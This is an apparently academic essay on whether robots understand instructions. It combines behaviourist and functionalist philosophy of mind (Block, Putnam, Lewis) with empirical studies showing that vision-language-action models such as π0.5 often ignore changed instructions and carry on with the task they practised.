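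Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend a scientist from Athens who visits Putnam's super-super-Spartans, tests them, and concludes that they feel no pain. They argue that she drew the conclusion her evidence supported, and that she would revise it if she came back with equipment for recording brain activity. This is a fair defence of the scientist, but in making it they concede Putnam's point, because the super-super-Spartans do feel pain and her conclusion was false.

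People worry that robots act as if they had minds when they have none, while few suspect that robots have minds and hide them. Block thinks Putnam's kind of example doesn't work for this worry. We can easily imagine an actor who perfectly fakes pain, but anyone who could perfectly fake intelligence in every situation would seem to need intelligence to do it.

### What a belief makes someone do

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised a different difficulty, which Block illustrates with ice cream. A behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream cone means being disposed to take one when offered. But a man who wants one will take it only if he realises it is ice cream and not, say, a tube of axle grease. He may also refuse because he doesn't want to owe anyone a favour. Defining the desire therefore requires mentioning his beliefs and other desires, and defining those requires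 mentioning further mental states. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, treats this as a standing problem for Ryle.

Likewise, one can't define Rob's belief that a rose has faded as a disposition to throw the rose out, because Rob's owner might collect faded roses for their petals. What Rob does with the rose depends on its goal. Even describing the behaviour can require referring to mental states. Block notes elsewhere that the same series of motions might be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on its mental cause.

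A behaviourist could answer Chisholm and Geach's objection by defining all the mental states together, but that would be functionalism. The alternative is to stop analysing beliefs and desires one at a time. Block's definition of intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly mentions no particular belief, and he accepts that the objection doesn't apply to it. This reply defends behaviourism about whether a robot understands things in general, but not about what the robot believes or wants on a given occasion, which is often what its owner needs to know.

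### A machine that looks everything up

Block repairs the behaviourist's definition so that it survives the older objections, then raises a new one. He imagines programmers who list every conversation people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite because vocabulary and typing speed are limited. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

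A very simple machine stores the list of sensible conversations. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person types again, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types its fourth. It will respond sensibly to anything. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every joke and argument in advance.

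He extends the idea to robots. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, and so only a finite number of image sequences in an hour. In principle, programmers could list a suitable movement for every sequence. The resulting robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation, purely by looking up its movements in the list.

The numbers are the obvious problem. Suppose that a conversation has 100 places, and that any of 1,000 sentences could go in each. The number of possible conversations is

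1,000¹⁰⁰ = (10³)¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10²²⁰ conversations. Block's own estimate of the number of conversations, which allows for many more sentences, is 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He also suggests a smaller machine that stores just one reply to each thing the other person might type. If that person fills 50 of the 100 places, this machine needs 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, branches, which is still 10⁷⁰ for every atom. A robot would need to store far more. A single black-and-white camera image made of 1,000 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰¹, which is more than the 10³⁰⁰ conversations in the first estimate.

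Palminteri and Wu think this means science can set the example aside, because scientists deal with what is physically possible. Even if someone could build the machine, searching its list would take so long that no one would mistake it for a fluent speaker. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable. Behaviourists were saying what intelligence is, and a conceivable case of the right behaviour without intelligence refutes such a claim.

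Block's argument is stronger on the question of what a mind is. A behaviourist who replies that real intelligence must manage without an astronomically large table is setting a condition on what happens inside the machine, which contradicts the behaviourist position that only behaviour counts. The table's impossibility does help with the more practical question of whether an actual robot is such a table. It can't be, because the 3 billion adjustable numbers in π0.5's backbone could not hold even the smallest of these lists.

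A robot could still work partly like Block's machine, by looking up stored answers. Block points out that real people get bored, misread things and ramble, so a small table and some tricks might be enough to match them in a test. Sophia does this on a small scale when it looks up motor positions in a table, although a language model still chooses the gesture. The shorter and more predictable the test, the more a robot could achieve with stored answers.

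### Whether changing intuitions could change the answer

Block's argument also depends on the reader agreeing that the table has no intelligence. He supports this with the example of a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knew the trick would credit Jones with the brilliance, so people already accept that a performance can mislead, depending on how someone produces it. The example is persuasive, but it still appeals to what people find natural to say, which could change.

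Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, suggests that public attitudes to AI could revive behaviourism in a new form, which treats the question of whether a machine is conscious as partly a matter of how people interpret it and live with it. He argues that as more people befriend AI systems, learn from them and fall in love with them, more will sincerely believe that the systems are conscious. Experts will struggle to correct them, because experts disagree about what consciousness is and some of their most famous arguments, including Searle's, rest on intuition. The next generation of experts will also be open to this influence, having grown up with AI tutors and friends.

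He considers an obvious objection, that the climate would still be changing if most of the public stopped believing in climate change. He replies that people who disagree about the climate can agree on what to measure, whereas people who disagree about machine consciousness can't. This is a better reason to doubt that anyone will settle the question soon than to think that popular opinion is part of the answer.

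Shevlin himself finds the ethical difficulties serious. When a cook drops a lobster into boiling water, it seems to matter whether the lobster suffers, however people feel about lobsters. He concludes that public attitudes should have some influence on how we classify machines, alongside what scientists learn about how the machines work, but shouldn't decide the matter.

He thinks this approach is less shocking for intelligence than for consciousness. It also has practical limits when applied to understanding, though it might seem to suit it. Suppose a family tells a robot not to let their grandmother climb the stairs alone. If the robot has only learned to block the staircase whenever it sees her, it will block her during a fire, whatever the family believes about its understanding.

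### What a robot's success could prove

Suppose that engineers build a robot that passes Harnad's test. A behaviourist concludes that it understands, and Searle still denies it. The robot's success can't show which of them is right, because it is consistent with both views. It could count in favour of behaviourism only if it were known on other grounds that the robot understands. The behaviourist can't infer this from the robot's behaviour without assuming that behaviour is enough, which is the point in dispute. Even if the robot were known to understand, it would only be one more case, besides people, in which behaviour and understanding go together. Showing that they are the same thing would take a further argument.

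A robot could in principle count against behaviourism if it behaved perfectly and we knew that it understood nothing. Block's machine is an imaginary example. But we would have to know that it understood nothing from something other than its behaviour, and a determined behaviourist would not accept that we knew it.

A robot that behaves in a certain way disproves the claim that no machine could. Descartes was confident that no machine could arrange words so as to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said in its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* observes that if we know something is a machine and it can do this, we have evidence against his assumption that there can't be thinking machines. Anyone who argues that people must have immaterial minds because no machine could talk as they do would then need a different argument.

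Language models trained on text have made two more recent predictions seem much less plausible. Robert French, in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, argued that only something that had a human body and had lived a human life could pass a rigorous version of Turing's typed test. He compared the test to judging people's strength by whether they can lift a rock that weighs many tonnes, since anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will. Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects indefinitely without ever having encountered any. Shevlin reports that people in recent studies mistook language models for humans nearly half the time, though the conversations were short and French had a much more demanding test in mind.

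Robots have refuted smaller claims of this kind. Apollo picked up the dropped bottle with its other hand, and that was enough to show that a machine need not follow a fixed sequence of motions. This is evidence only against the view that no machine could do so.

### Behaviour as evidence

One can reject behaviourism and still think that behaviour is good evidence of a mind. Palminteri and Wu take this position about consciousness. They accept a functionalist account of what mental processes are, but deny that researchers must find the right computations inside a machine before attributing consciousness to it. Scientists don't agree on which computations those would be, and they can't simply identify them by inspecting a large neural network or a brain. In people, scientists infer mental processes from behaviour.

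Palminteri and Wu express the inference with Bayes' theorem, where C is the mental property and B is the behaviour:

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B)

P(C | B) is the probability of the property once we have seen the behaviour. It depends on the probability of the behaviour if the property is present, P(B | C), the probability of the property before we see the behaviour, P(C), and the overall probability of the behaviour, P(B). Palminteri and Wu set P(C) at 1 for other people and very low for language models, which are physically unlike anything known to be conscious.

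Bayes' theorem applies to understanding as well. In a made-up example, a robot has a 10% chance of understanding a request to sort a family's laundry, and a 90% chance of sorting it correctly if it does understand. The robot then sorts the laundry correctly. If a robot without understanding would succeed only 1% of the time, the overall chance of correct sorting is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.099, and the probability that the robot understands rises to 0.09 / 0.099, or about 91%. If a robot without understanding would succeed half the time, because its training included very similar laundry, the same behaviour raises the probability only to about 17%.

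Palminteri and Wu explain the debate about language models by noting that fluent conversation was powerful evidence of consciousness when it came only from conscious beings, but became much weaker evidence once engineers trained machines to produce it. They conclude that current language models are very likely not conscious, and mention that the models lack continuity between conversations, a coherent character, several senses working together, and a body. Sophia has a body, combines sound with camera images and keeps a long-term memory. It would be strange to count those gaps against language models and give a robot no credit for partly filling them.

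Vorobeva and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this argument in a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference. They reject the claims that consciousness is behaviour and that behaviour is sufficient evidence of consciousness. They use Block's table against the first claim. Against the second, they argue that we can infer people's mental states from their behaviour only because we already assume that people are built alike. When a woman pulls her hand off a stove, we infer pain because we assume that pain connects the heat to the movement in human beings. A computer program might connect them in any number of ways. They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that, without strong assumptions about how a system works, the number of observations needed to identify it grows exponentially with the complexity of its behaviour.

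Some of their criticism is too demanding. They object that Bayesian reasoning can't turn an insufficient reason into a sufficient one, but Palminteri and Wu claim only to make consciousness more or less probable, and a detective can have good evidence without proof. The point about people being built alike is stronger. In the laundry example, the conclusion depended on how often a robot without understanding would succeed, and nobody can estimate that without knowing something about how the robot was trained and how it works. Palminteri and Wu partly allow for this, since they let facts about a system's design affect how probable its consciousness seems before anyone considers its behaviour.

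They also want tests that a robot would be unlikely to pass without the property being tested. Ordinary success rates often don't meet this standard, because some robots complete a task without using the instruction at all. A better test for Rob would keep the same vase and change the request from the faded rose to the freshest one.

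## Whether robots act on what an instruction means

Suppose engineers train Rob on recordings from many homes, and every recording with a vase of roses comes with the instruction to throw out the faded one. Rob could learn to throw out a faded rose whenever its camera shows a vase. It would then carry out the request reliably while ignoring the instruction, and its owner would notice only when she asked for something else. Several teams of researchers have tested for this by keeping the scene the same and changing or removing the instruction. Some of them call this a counterfactual test.

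### When the scene gives the instruction away

Engineers often collect training data by having someone perform one task over and over in one scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that a model can then work out the instruction from the camera image. They describe the problem with an inequality from information theory:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

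The right-hand side is the entropy of the instruction given the scene. It measures how uncertain someone who sees only the scene would be about the instruction. The left-hand side is the mutual information between instruction and action, or how much of that uncertainty goes away when the same person also sees what the robot does:

I(instruction; action | scene) = H(instruction | scene) − H(instruction | action, scene)

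The last term is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. It can't be negative, so the robot's movement can't reveal more about the instruction than was still unknown.

Entropy is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If ten instructions are equally common in a scene, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the robot in the recordings always does as instructed, watching it removes all 3.3 bits of uncertainty. But if every recording of the scene has the same instruction, both sides of the inequality are zero.

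In that case, a model that uses the words and a model that ignores them can fit the recordings equally well, so training doesn't favour the one that uses them. Lian and colleagues go further and say the bound prevents a model from learning to depend on the words at all. This seems too strong, because the bound limits only what the recordings contain. A model might still rely on words partly because of its earlier training on images and text.

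Lian and colleagues tested how far a model can get without instructions by training one version normally and another on camera images alone. They compared the two on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. In three of its four suites, each scene goes with a single task, and the image-only version did almost as well as the normal one. In the fourth suite, Goal, the image-only version had a success rate of 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the normal version.

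This is very close to what blind guessing predicts. According to *LIBERO* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the Goal suite has ten tasks that share the same objects in the same places and differ only in what the robot should achieve. Suppose a model ignores the instruction and performs task 1 with probability p₁, task 2 with probability p₂, and so on. Its average success rate over the ten tasks is

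(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10 ≤ 1/10

since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. It makes no difference whether the model always performs the same task or picks one at random.

The experiment shows that a model doesn't need instructions for most of LIBERO, but a model trained with instructions might still use them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models that others had trained with instructions, removing the instructions only at test time. The last two columns of the table give the results for π0.5.

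| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions | π0.5 with instructions | π0.5 with instructions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

π0.5 still completed more than half the tasks in the first three suites with no instruction at all. But its success rate fell substantially, so the words had been affecting its movements even where the scene made them redundant. Some of the fall may also have come from the strangeness of a blank instruction. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 98.2% on the Object suite without instructions and 98.4% with them.

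### Changing the instruction but not the scene

One way to test whether a robot understands an instruction is to reword it. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*. Some rewordings were hard to follow, such as telling the robot to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" instead of to push the plate. Rewording lowered success rates by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change they tried.

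A model may cope well with rewording either because it is good at language or because it ignores language. To tell these apart, Fei and colleagues changed what the instruction meant. For tasks such as picking up the alphabet soup, they kept the scene the same but told the robot to pick up the tomato sauce instead. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the cases they describe, the robot carried on with the old task. In one, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

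In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", and the robot followed nearly the same path as before. When they took the bottle away, the robot still reached for where it had been. These are individual examples, but Zhou and colleagues also ran 50 trials per task and found that models with success rates above 90% failed almost completely when the task changed. The models did nearly as badly when the task stayed the same but the objects moved. Some of these failures therefore have little to do with language, since a robot that can't find a bottle in a new place would fail even if it understood the instruction.

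Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, avoided this problem by leaving every object where it was. They added 59 tasks to LIBERO's 40 by changing one part of the instruction at a time, and checked in the simulator that each new task was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. π0.5 succeeded in 223 of 760 trials when the instruction named a different object to pick up, and in none of the 260 trials when the instruction named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate.

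Even this doesn't prove that π0.5 ignored the destination, because it might have been unable to put a bowl on that stove without having practised the movement. To address this, Fang and colleagues recorded which object the robot's gripper touched. Across their new tasks, π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction 30.8% of the time and completed the requested task 13.2% of the time. It completed the old task instead of the requested one 60.9% of the time.

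They then removed the old task's object from one group of scenes and gave the robot the same new instructions. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So in many of the earlier failures, the robot could make the requested movement but failed because the familiar object was present.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave π0.5 instructions that began with "do not". It performed the forbidden task in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% when they told it to do the task. The difference could easily be chance, but a robot that understood "do not" would almost never have performed the forbidden task.

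### Where the words affect the movement

The words can get into the model even when it fails in these ways. Grant and colleagues could identify the kind of instruction given to each of five models from its internal activity, with over 99% accuracy, but the models often made little use of this information. Wulff and Cangelosi looked for where the words make a difference within the action expert, the part of the model that produces movements.

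Their main check was activation patching, which works by transplanting part of one computation into another. Suppose the original instruction mentions the left plate. The researchers run the model on it and save the numbers that each layer of the action expert produces, which are called activations. They then run the model on the same images with a corrupted instruction that mentions the right plate. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones. The effect of the layer is

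effect = error after the replacement − error in the corrupted run

The error is the gap between the velocity the model predicts and the target velocity from the recorded movement. If replacing the activations at a layer changes the error a lot, that layer carries information from the instruction that matters to the movement.

Activation patching takes a separate run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi began with attribution patching, which uses the slope of the error to estimate all the effects at once. They then checked selected layers with activation patching. They used 10,000 moments from recordings of ten long LIBERO tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

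Reversed directions and empty instructions had strong effects, but naming an absent object had a weak one. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object changed the movement about as much as using a synonym did. This is unexpected if the model finds the object by matching the noun to something on the table, because an instruction to pick up an absent trombone should then change the movement much more than one that says "cup" instead of "mug".

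The results for GR00T N1.7 are more reliable because the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.95 on that model, compared with only 0.09 on π0.5. The methods disagreed most about reversed directions, where one found a positive effect and the other a negative one.

The study also cannot show whether either model interpreted an instruction correctly, as Wulff and Cangelosi point out. They compared every prediction with the original recording, in which the arm goes to the left plate. If a model was given the word "right" and correctly aimed for the right plate, its error would go up, just as if the arm had wandered off. The study shows where language affects the movement, but finding out whether the effect is correct would require letting the robot act and seeing which plate the arm went to.

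### How far these results reach

These models are small by current standards, and their makers or other researchers had tuned them on a narrow set of simulated tasks. LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, so tuning on LIBERO may have taught a model to ignore words it would otherwise have used. None of the teams tested Google DeepMind's robots, which use larger models and more varied data. An orchestrator might also understand requests much better than π0.5 does, but that would be little help if the action model ignored the orchestrator's instructions.

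The problem has also appeared on a real robot. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a Franka arm, using 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and a single demonstration of each of two others. In a scene with three identical cups in a row, most of the training was on the middle cup. The robot touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when the target was one of the outer cups and 30% when it was the other. It did better with a cube and a basketball that weren't in its demonstrations, succeeding in 50% and 60% of trials. Fang and colleagues deliberately made the training unbalanced, so we can't tell from their results how often the problem would occur in a robot with more balanced training.

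A more serious objection is that some models clearly do use language when they have to. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained models on the ten Goal tasks and then reworded the instructions. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.0% to 73.6%, but a model that ignored the words would have succeeded only about 10% of the time. When they gave a modified version of π0.5 the instruction for another of the ten tasks, its success on the original task fell from 75.6% to 2.9%.

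Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all such models ignore instructions is therefore too strong, at least for π0.5, which they didn't test. π0.5 uses words to choose among tasks it has practised in a scene, but it often can't carry out a task it hasn't practised there, even when the instruction only combines familiar words. This matters for understanding because people who know what "bowl", "plate" and "stove" mean don't need separate lessons for putting the bowl on the plate and putting it on the stove.

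Larger models may handle reworded instructions better. In the rewording test, the much smaller SmolVLA scored only 4.5%, and another small model, VLA-Adapter, scored 46.8%. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and Zhang raised SmolVLA's score to 49.1% by changing how the instruction enters the model, without training it on any reworded instructions.

Training against the shortcut also helps. Lian and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the model when its planned action makes the instruction easier to predict than the scene alone does:

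log p(instruction | action, scene) − log p(instruction | scene)

If the instruction can be guessed from the scene alone, the model gains nothing from this term by doing what the scene suggests. When a real robot arm had to pick out one of four vegetables, the new training raised its success rate from 59.2% to 80.8%. With a block of a colour that the robot hadn't been trained to pick up, successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 30, which is still poor.

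Fang and colleagues left the original model as it was and changed how they used it. They computed one movement with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerated the difference:

movement = movement without words + 1.5 × (movement with words − movement without words)

Suppose the arm would move 4 cm to the right without words and 2 cm with them. The formula multiplies that difference by 1.5, giving 4 + 1.5 × (2 − 4) = 1 cm. When a separately trained model supplied the movement without words, the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the named object rose from 30.8% to 46.3%. Exaggerating the effect of the words could help only if they were already changing the arm's movement in the right direction. The improvement is therefore some evidence that π0.5 had linked words to the right objects, but too weakly to override the movements it would make without them.

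Training on more examples has had mixed results. When Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on one of their new tasks, its success rate on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%, which they put down to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from zero to 28%, but mixing the same five with all 40 original tasks raised it to only 4%. Teaching a robot a new sentence is evidently much easier than teaching it what each word contributes.

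People also take shortcuts. A barista may start making a regular customer's coffee before the customer orders. This is a sensible use of context, and it doesn't suggest that the barista fails to understand orders. If the customer asks for tea, the barista will normally make tea. People do sometimes slip and make the usual coffee anyway, so an occasional failure is compatible with understanding. But π0.5 performed the old task in 60.9% of trials, which is harder to excuse as a slip.

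### What success rates leave out

Lian and colleagues' figures allow the same kind of calculation as the laundry example, this time with measured success rates. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model uses its instructions, and succeeds as often as their normal version, or that it ignores them, and succeeds as often as the version trained without them. After one success on the Object suite, the probability that it uses them is

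0.988 / (0.988 + 0.996) ≈ 0.50

so we have learned nothing. After one success on the Goal suite, it is

0.974 / (0.974 + 0.098) ≈ 0.91

The two success rates, 98.8% and 97.4%, look almost the same on a leaderboard, but a robot that ignored the instructions would have scored differently in the two cases. A researcher can measure that score only by removing or changing the instructions.

Passing such a test wouldn't settle whether a robot understands, since Block's lookup table could in principle pass it too. Failing is more informative, because philosophers with rival theories agree about what it shows. For a behaviourist like Ryle, understanding a request includes being disposed to act differently if the request is different. For a functionalist, the words have to help cause the movement in the right way. If Rob keeps throwing out the faded rose when its owner asks it to throw out the freshest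 one, the behaviourist and the functionalist can both agree with Searle that it doesn't understand her.

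## Whether a robot has states that work as beliefs, desires and intentions

A functionalist who asks whether Rob understands its owner is asking whether anything inside Rob plays the roles that beliefs, desires and intentions play in people. Answering requires a description of those roles that doesn't rely on mental words, because "a belief is whatever does what beliefs do" doesn't help an engineer looking at a neural network. Functionalists have developed two main ways of writing such a description.

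### The mind as a machine table

One way comes from the theory of computing. A machine table lists, for every combination of an inner state and an input, what the machine puts out and which state it goes into next. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents):

| Input | In state 1 | In state 2 |
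|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

The table doesn't specify what the two states physically are. State 1 might be the position of a lever or the charge in a circuit, as long as it leads to the right outputs and next states. One could call state 1 "wanting a dime" and state 2 "wanting a nickel". No functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything, but in the simplest version of functionalism, people's mental states are defined in the same way, by a vastly larger table.

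In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) applies the idea to pain. He replaces the coins with signals from the senses, the cans with movements, and the fixed outcomes with probabilities. Pain is then a state of the whole organism, identified by its place among the other states in the table. He adds that the organism must be able to learn from experience and must have something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes.

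Putnam's opponents held that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam replied that they would have to find one such state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. They would have to do the same for every other mental state, so their theory fails if, for example, hunger has a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that one mental state can have many physical forms. This is why functionalists take robots seriously, since a robot's circuits might realise the same mental states as an octopus's nerve cells.

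The simple version is awkward to apply to Rob, though, because a Coke machine is in only one state at a time, whereas a person who wants a cup also has beliefs about where the cups are. Putnam says that everything is an automaton of this kind under some description, so a functionalist has to say which machine tables count.

### Defining wanting and believing together

The other way defines many mental states at once. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces it with a detective in a country house who explains a murder by telling a story about X, Y and Z. In the story, for example, Y set a time bomb in the attic and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names, so they learn what the names mean from the story alone. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, then they are X, Y and Z. The detective could have begun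 with "There are three people such that" and explained just as much. Philosophers call a sentence of that form a Ramsey sentence.

Lewis suggests that words like "belief" work as though someone had introduced them by telling a story made up of the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states, the senses and behaviour affect one another. Replacing the mental words in the story with variables defines them all together. The definition then contains neither "belief" nor "desire", which avoids Chisholm and Geach's difficulty that one can't define a belief without mentioning a desire.

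Suppose the only platitudes about wanting and believing concerned cups and drawers. The sentence might then be:

There are states x and y such that

- a cup going into the drawer in plain view tends to cause x;
- the spoken words "Bring me a cup" tend to cause y;
- x and y together tend to cause the opening of the drawer, though neither does so alone; and
- an open drawer in plain view with no cup in it tends to end x but not y.

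Here x is believing that there is a cup in the drawer, and y is wanting a cup. If T(x, y) stands for the four conditions, and ∃x means "there is a state x such that", the definitions are:

Rob believes there is a cup in the drawer if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and Rob is in x]

Rob wants a cup if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and Rob is in y]

Robots can already come close to fitting a description like this. *ActMem* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on a task in which someone hides a block under one of several cups. The cups then look alike, and the robot has to pick the right one. It succeeded in 75% of 40 trials. Something inside the robot must have registered the block being hidden, lasted after the block was out of sight, and affected what the arm did.

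A motorised drawer could also satisfy the sentence. One switch turns on when a cup breaks a beam of light on its way into the drawer, and another turns on when a chip recognises four spoken words. The motor runs only when both switches are on. If the drawer opens and a scale inside registers no weight, the first switch turns off. Nobody would say this drawer wants a cup. Block makes the same point about pain, using a machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch".

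The obvious reply is that four platitudes are far too few. Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates a person to any proposition, much as temperature relates an object to a number. The full sentence would therefore contain general rules that cover keys, coats and trains as well as cups. The drawer satisfies only one instance of those rules. Rob satisfies many more, and researchers can investigate how many.

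### What a belief has to do

A state works as a belief only if it responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and serves whatever goals its owner has. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if the belief were true.

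Robots do fairly well at responding to evidence they can see. For example, a robot can look in a pot to check whether it is full of water. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, considers it natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper, but points out that one can't ask a simple text-only system whether the pot is full.

Robots do less well once the evidence is out of sight, because most action models have no information about the scene beyond the current camera images. Dong and colleagues tested two systems on 26 simulated tasks in which the right action depends on something no longer visible. π0.5 completed 21.5% of its trials, and their own system, ActMem, completed 71.1%. ActMem uses a vision-language model that takes in about two minutes of video and writes down what the robot should do next. Dong and colleagues say that tasks lasting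 tens of minutes would need some way of selecting what to keep. By contrast, a person who puts a cup in a drawer before lunch usually still believes it is there afterwards.

An orchestrator could instead store the sentence "the cup is in the drawer" in a file and retrieve it after lunch. A functionalist has no reason to object, since what matters is what the stored sentence does, wherever it is kept. But Goldstein and Levinstein say that current language-model agents start each session afresh, with no lasting set of beliefs to build on.

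Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that people have a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed when people use it, so the model might seem to have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to new information within a conversation, even though they don't retain it afterwards, and that people forget things too.

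Engineers can make a robot learn something permanently by training it further, but this may damage what it learned before. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measures the damage. In this study, two models learned ten simulated tasks one after another. Its forgetting score for each task is

success just after learning the task − average success on it after learning later tasks

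Forgetting is measured here as the drop from a robot's initial success rate on a task to its average while it learns later tasks, so a fall from 90% to 20% scores 0.7. On LIBERO's Object tasks, GR00T N1.5 scored 0.75 and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored 0.70. Forgetting almost disappeared when the training mixed in a fifth of the data from earlier tasks. With 2% of the old data, the score was still about 0.1 to 0.2, though small models trained from scratch did much worse. A little retraining quickly restored the lost skills, so the models had kept something of them.

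These are skills rather than beliefs, but in everyday psychology we assume that both normally accumulate. Someone who learns where the cups are doesn't forget how to fold a towel, and she doesn't have to keep practising a fifth of everything she has learned.

Action models seem weakest at combining what they have learned and using it for new goals. In Hou and Zhao's tests, π0.5 never managed to take a familiar object to a newly named destination. Someone who believes a block is under the left cup can use that belief to find the block, tell a friend where it is, or avoid that cup when pouring tea. In Dong and colleagues' task, the robot used its record of the block only to find it, so its success doesn't show that it could use the record for other goals. An orchestrator is likely to do better, because the weather forecast that led it to pack a rain jacket could also lead it to suggest an earlier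 taxi.

### Wanting and intending

A desire has to guide the choice of means to a goal. When a bottle slipped from its right hand, the robot Apollo switched to its left, changing the means but keeping the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a language-model agent gets its goals from outside, through the user's instructions. This isn't a strong reason to deny that the agent has desires, since an employee may want to finish a report only because her manager asked for it.

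However, the employee can also weigh the report against having lunch or caring for a sick child. Putnam's preference function ranks options in this way, but a robot with a single instruction has no competing goals to rank.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, while a person who has agreed to fetch a cup will still fetch it if someone rewords the request. In reply, they suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the outputs.

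Neither reply is very satisfying for a robot. If each session creates a new agent, no agent in the kitchen this morning still wants to do what the owner asked last night. Explaining a robot's behavior as an attempt to please predicts very little, because almost anything it does could count as one.

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque described intention as choice with commitment. Someone who intends to fetch a cup has settled on fetching it, and keeps trying until she has it or concludes she can't get it. The closest equivalent in a robot is the orchestrator's written plan, together with its ability to detect success. That ability is unreliable, and DeepMind's orchestrator often misjudged how far a job had progressed. ActMem's robot succeeded in 65% of trials when it had to count the tissues it pulled from a box, and in 60% when it had to search a cabinet and remember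 which drawers it had checked.

ActMem also lacks much of the commitment. It plans 16 small movements, carries out 10 and then works out its current subtask again. To save time, it first checks whether the previous subtask still fits, but Dong and colleagues designed this check so that ActMem arrives at the same subtask as it would without it. An earlier choice therefore influences the next one only through what the video shows the robot has already done. By contrast, a person who has decided to take the train stops comparing it with the bus, even if the two options were almost equally good. An orchestrator's plan can influence its later choices in this way if the text of the plan remains part of its input.

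### Whether the written thoughts do any work

Some robots write out their thoughts. For a functionalist, these thoughts count as a record of what the robot believes and intends only if they help cause what it does. Gemini Robotics 1.5 did better with its written thoughts switched on, but the extra computation used to write them might have helped more than their content did.

Dong and colleagues partly separated the two. When ActMem writes a subtask such as "close the middle drawer", it passes on to the action expert both the words and the hidden states, the numbers that the network computed in the course of writing them. The researchers compared this with versions that lacked the hidden states or the earlier video:

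| Version | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| No earlier video | 17.7% |
| Earlier video, but only the words passed on | 40.4% |
| Earlier video, with words and hidden states passed on | 52.3% |

The earlier video added 34.6 percentage points. The version that passed on only words gained 22.7 points, about two thirds of that. The words can therefore guide much of what the robot does, but the hidden states seem to add something. Altering a single running model would give stronger evidence, because here the researchers trained each version separately, and the versions may have learned to use the words differently.

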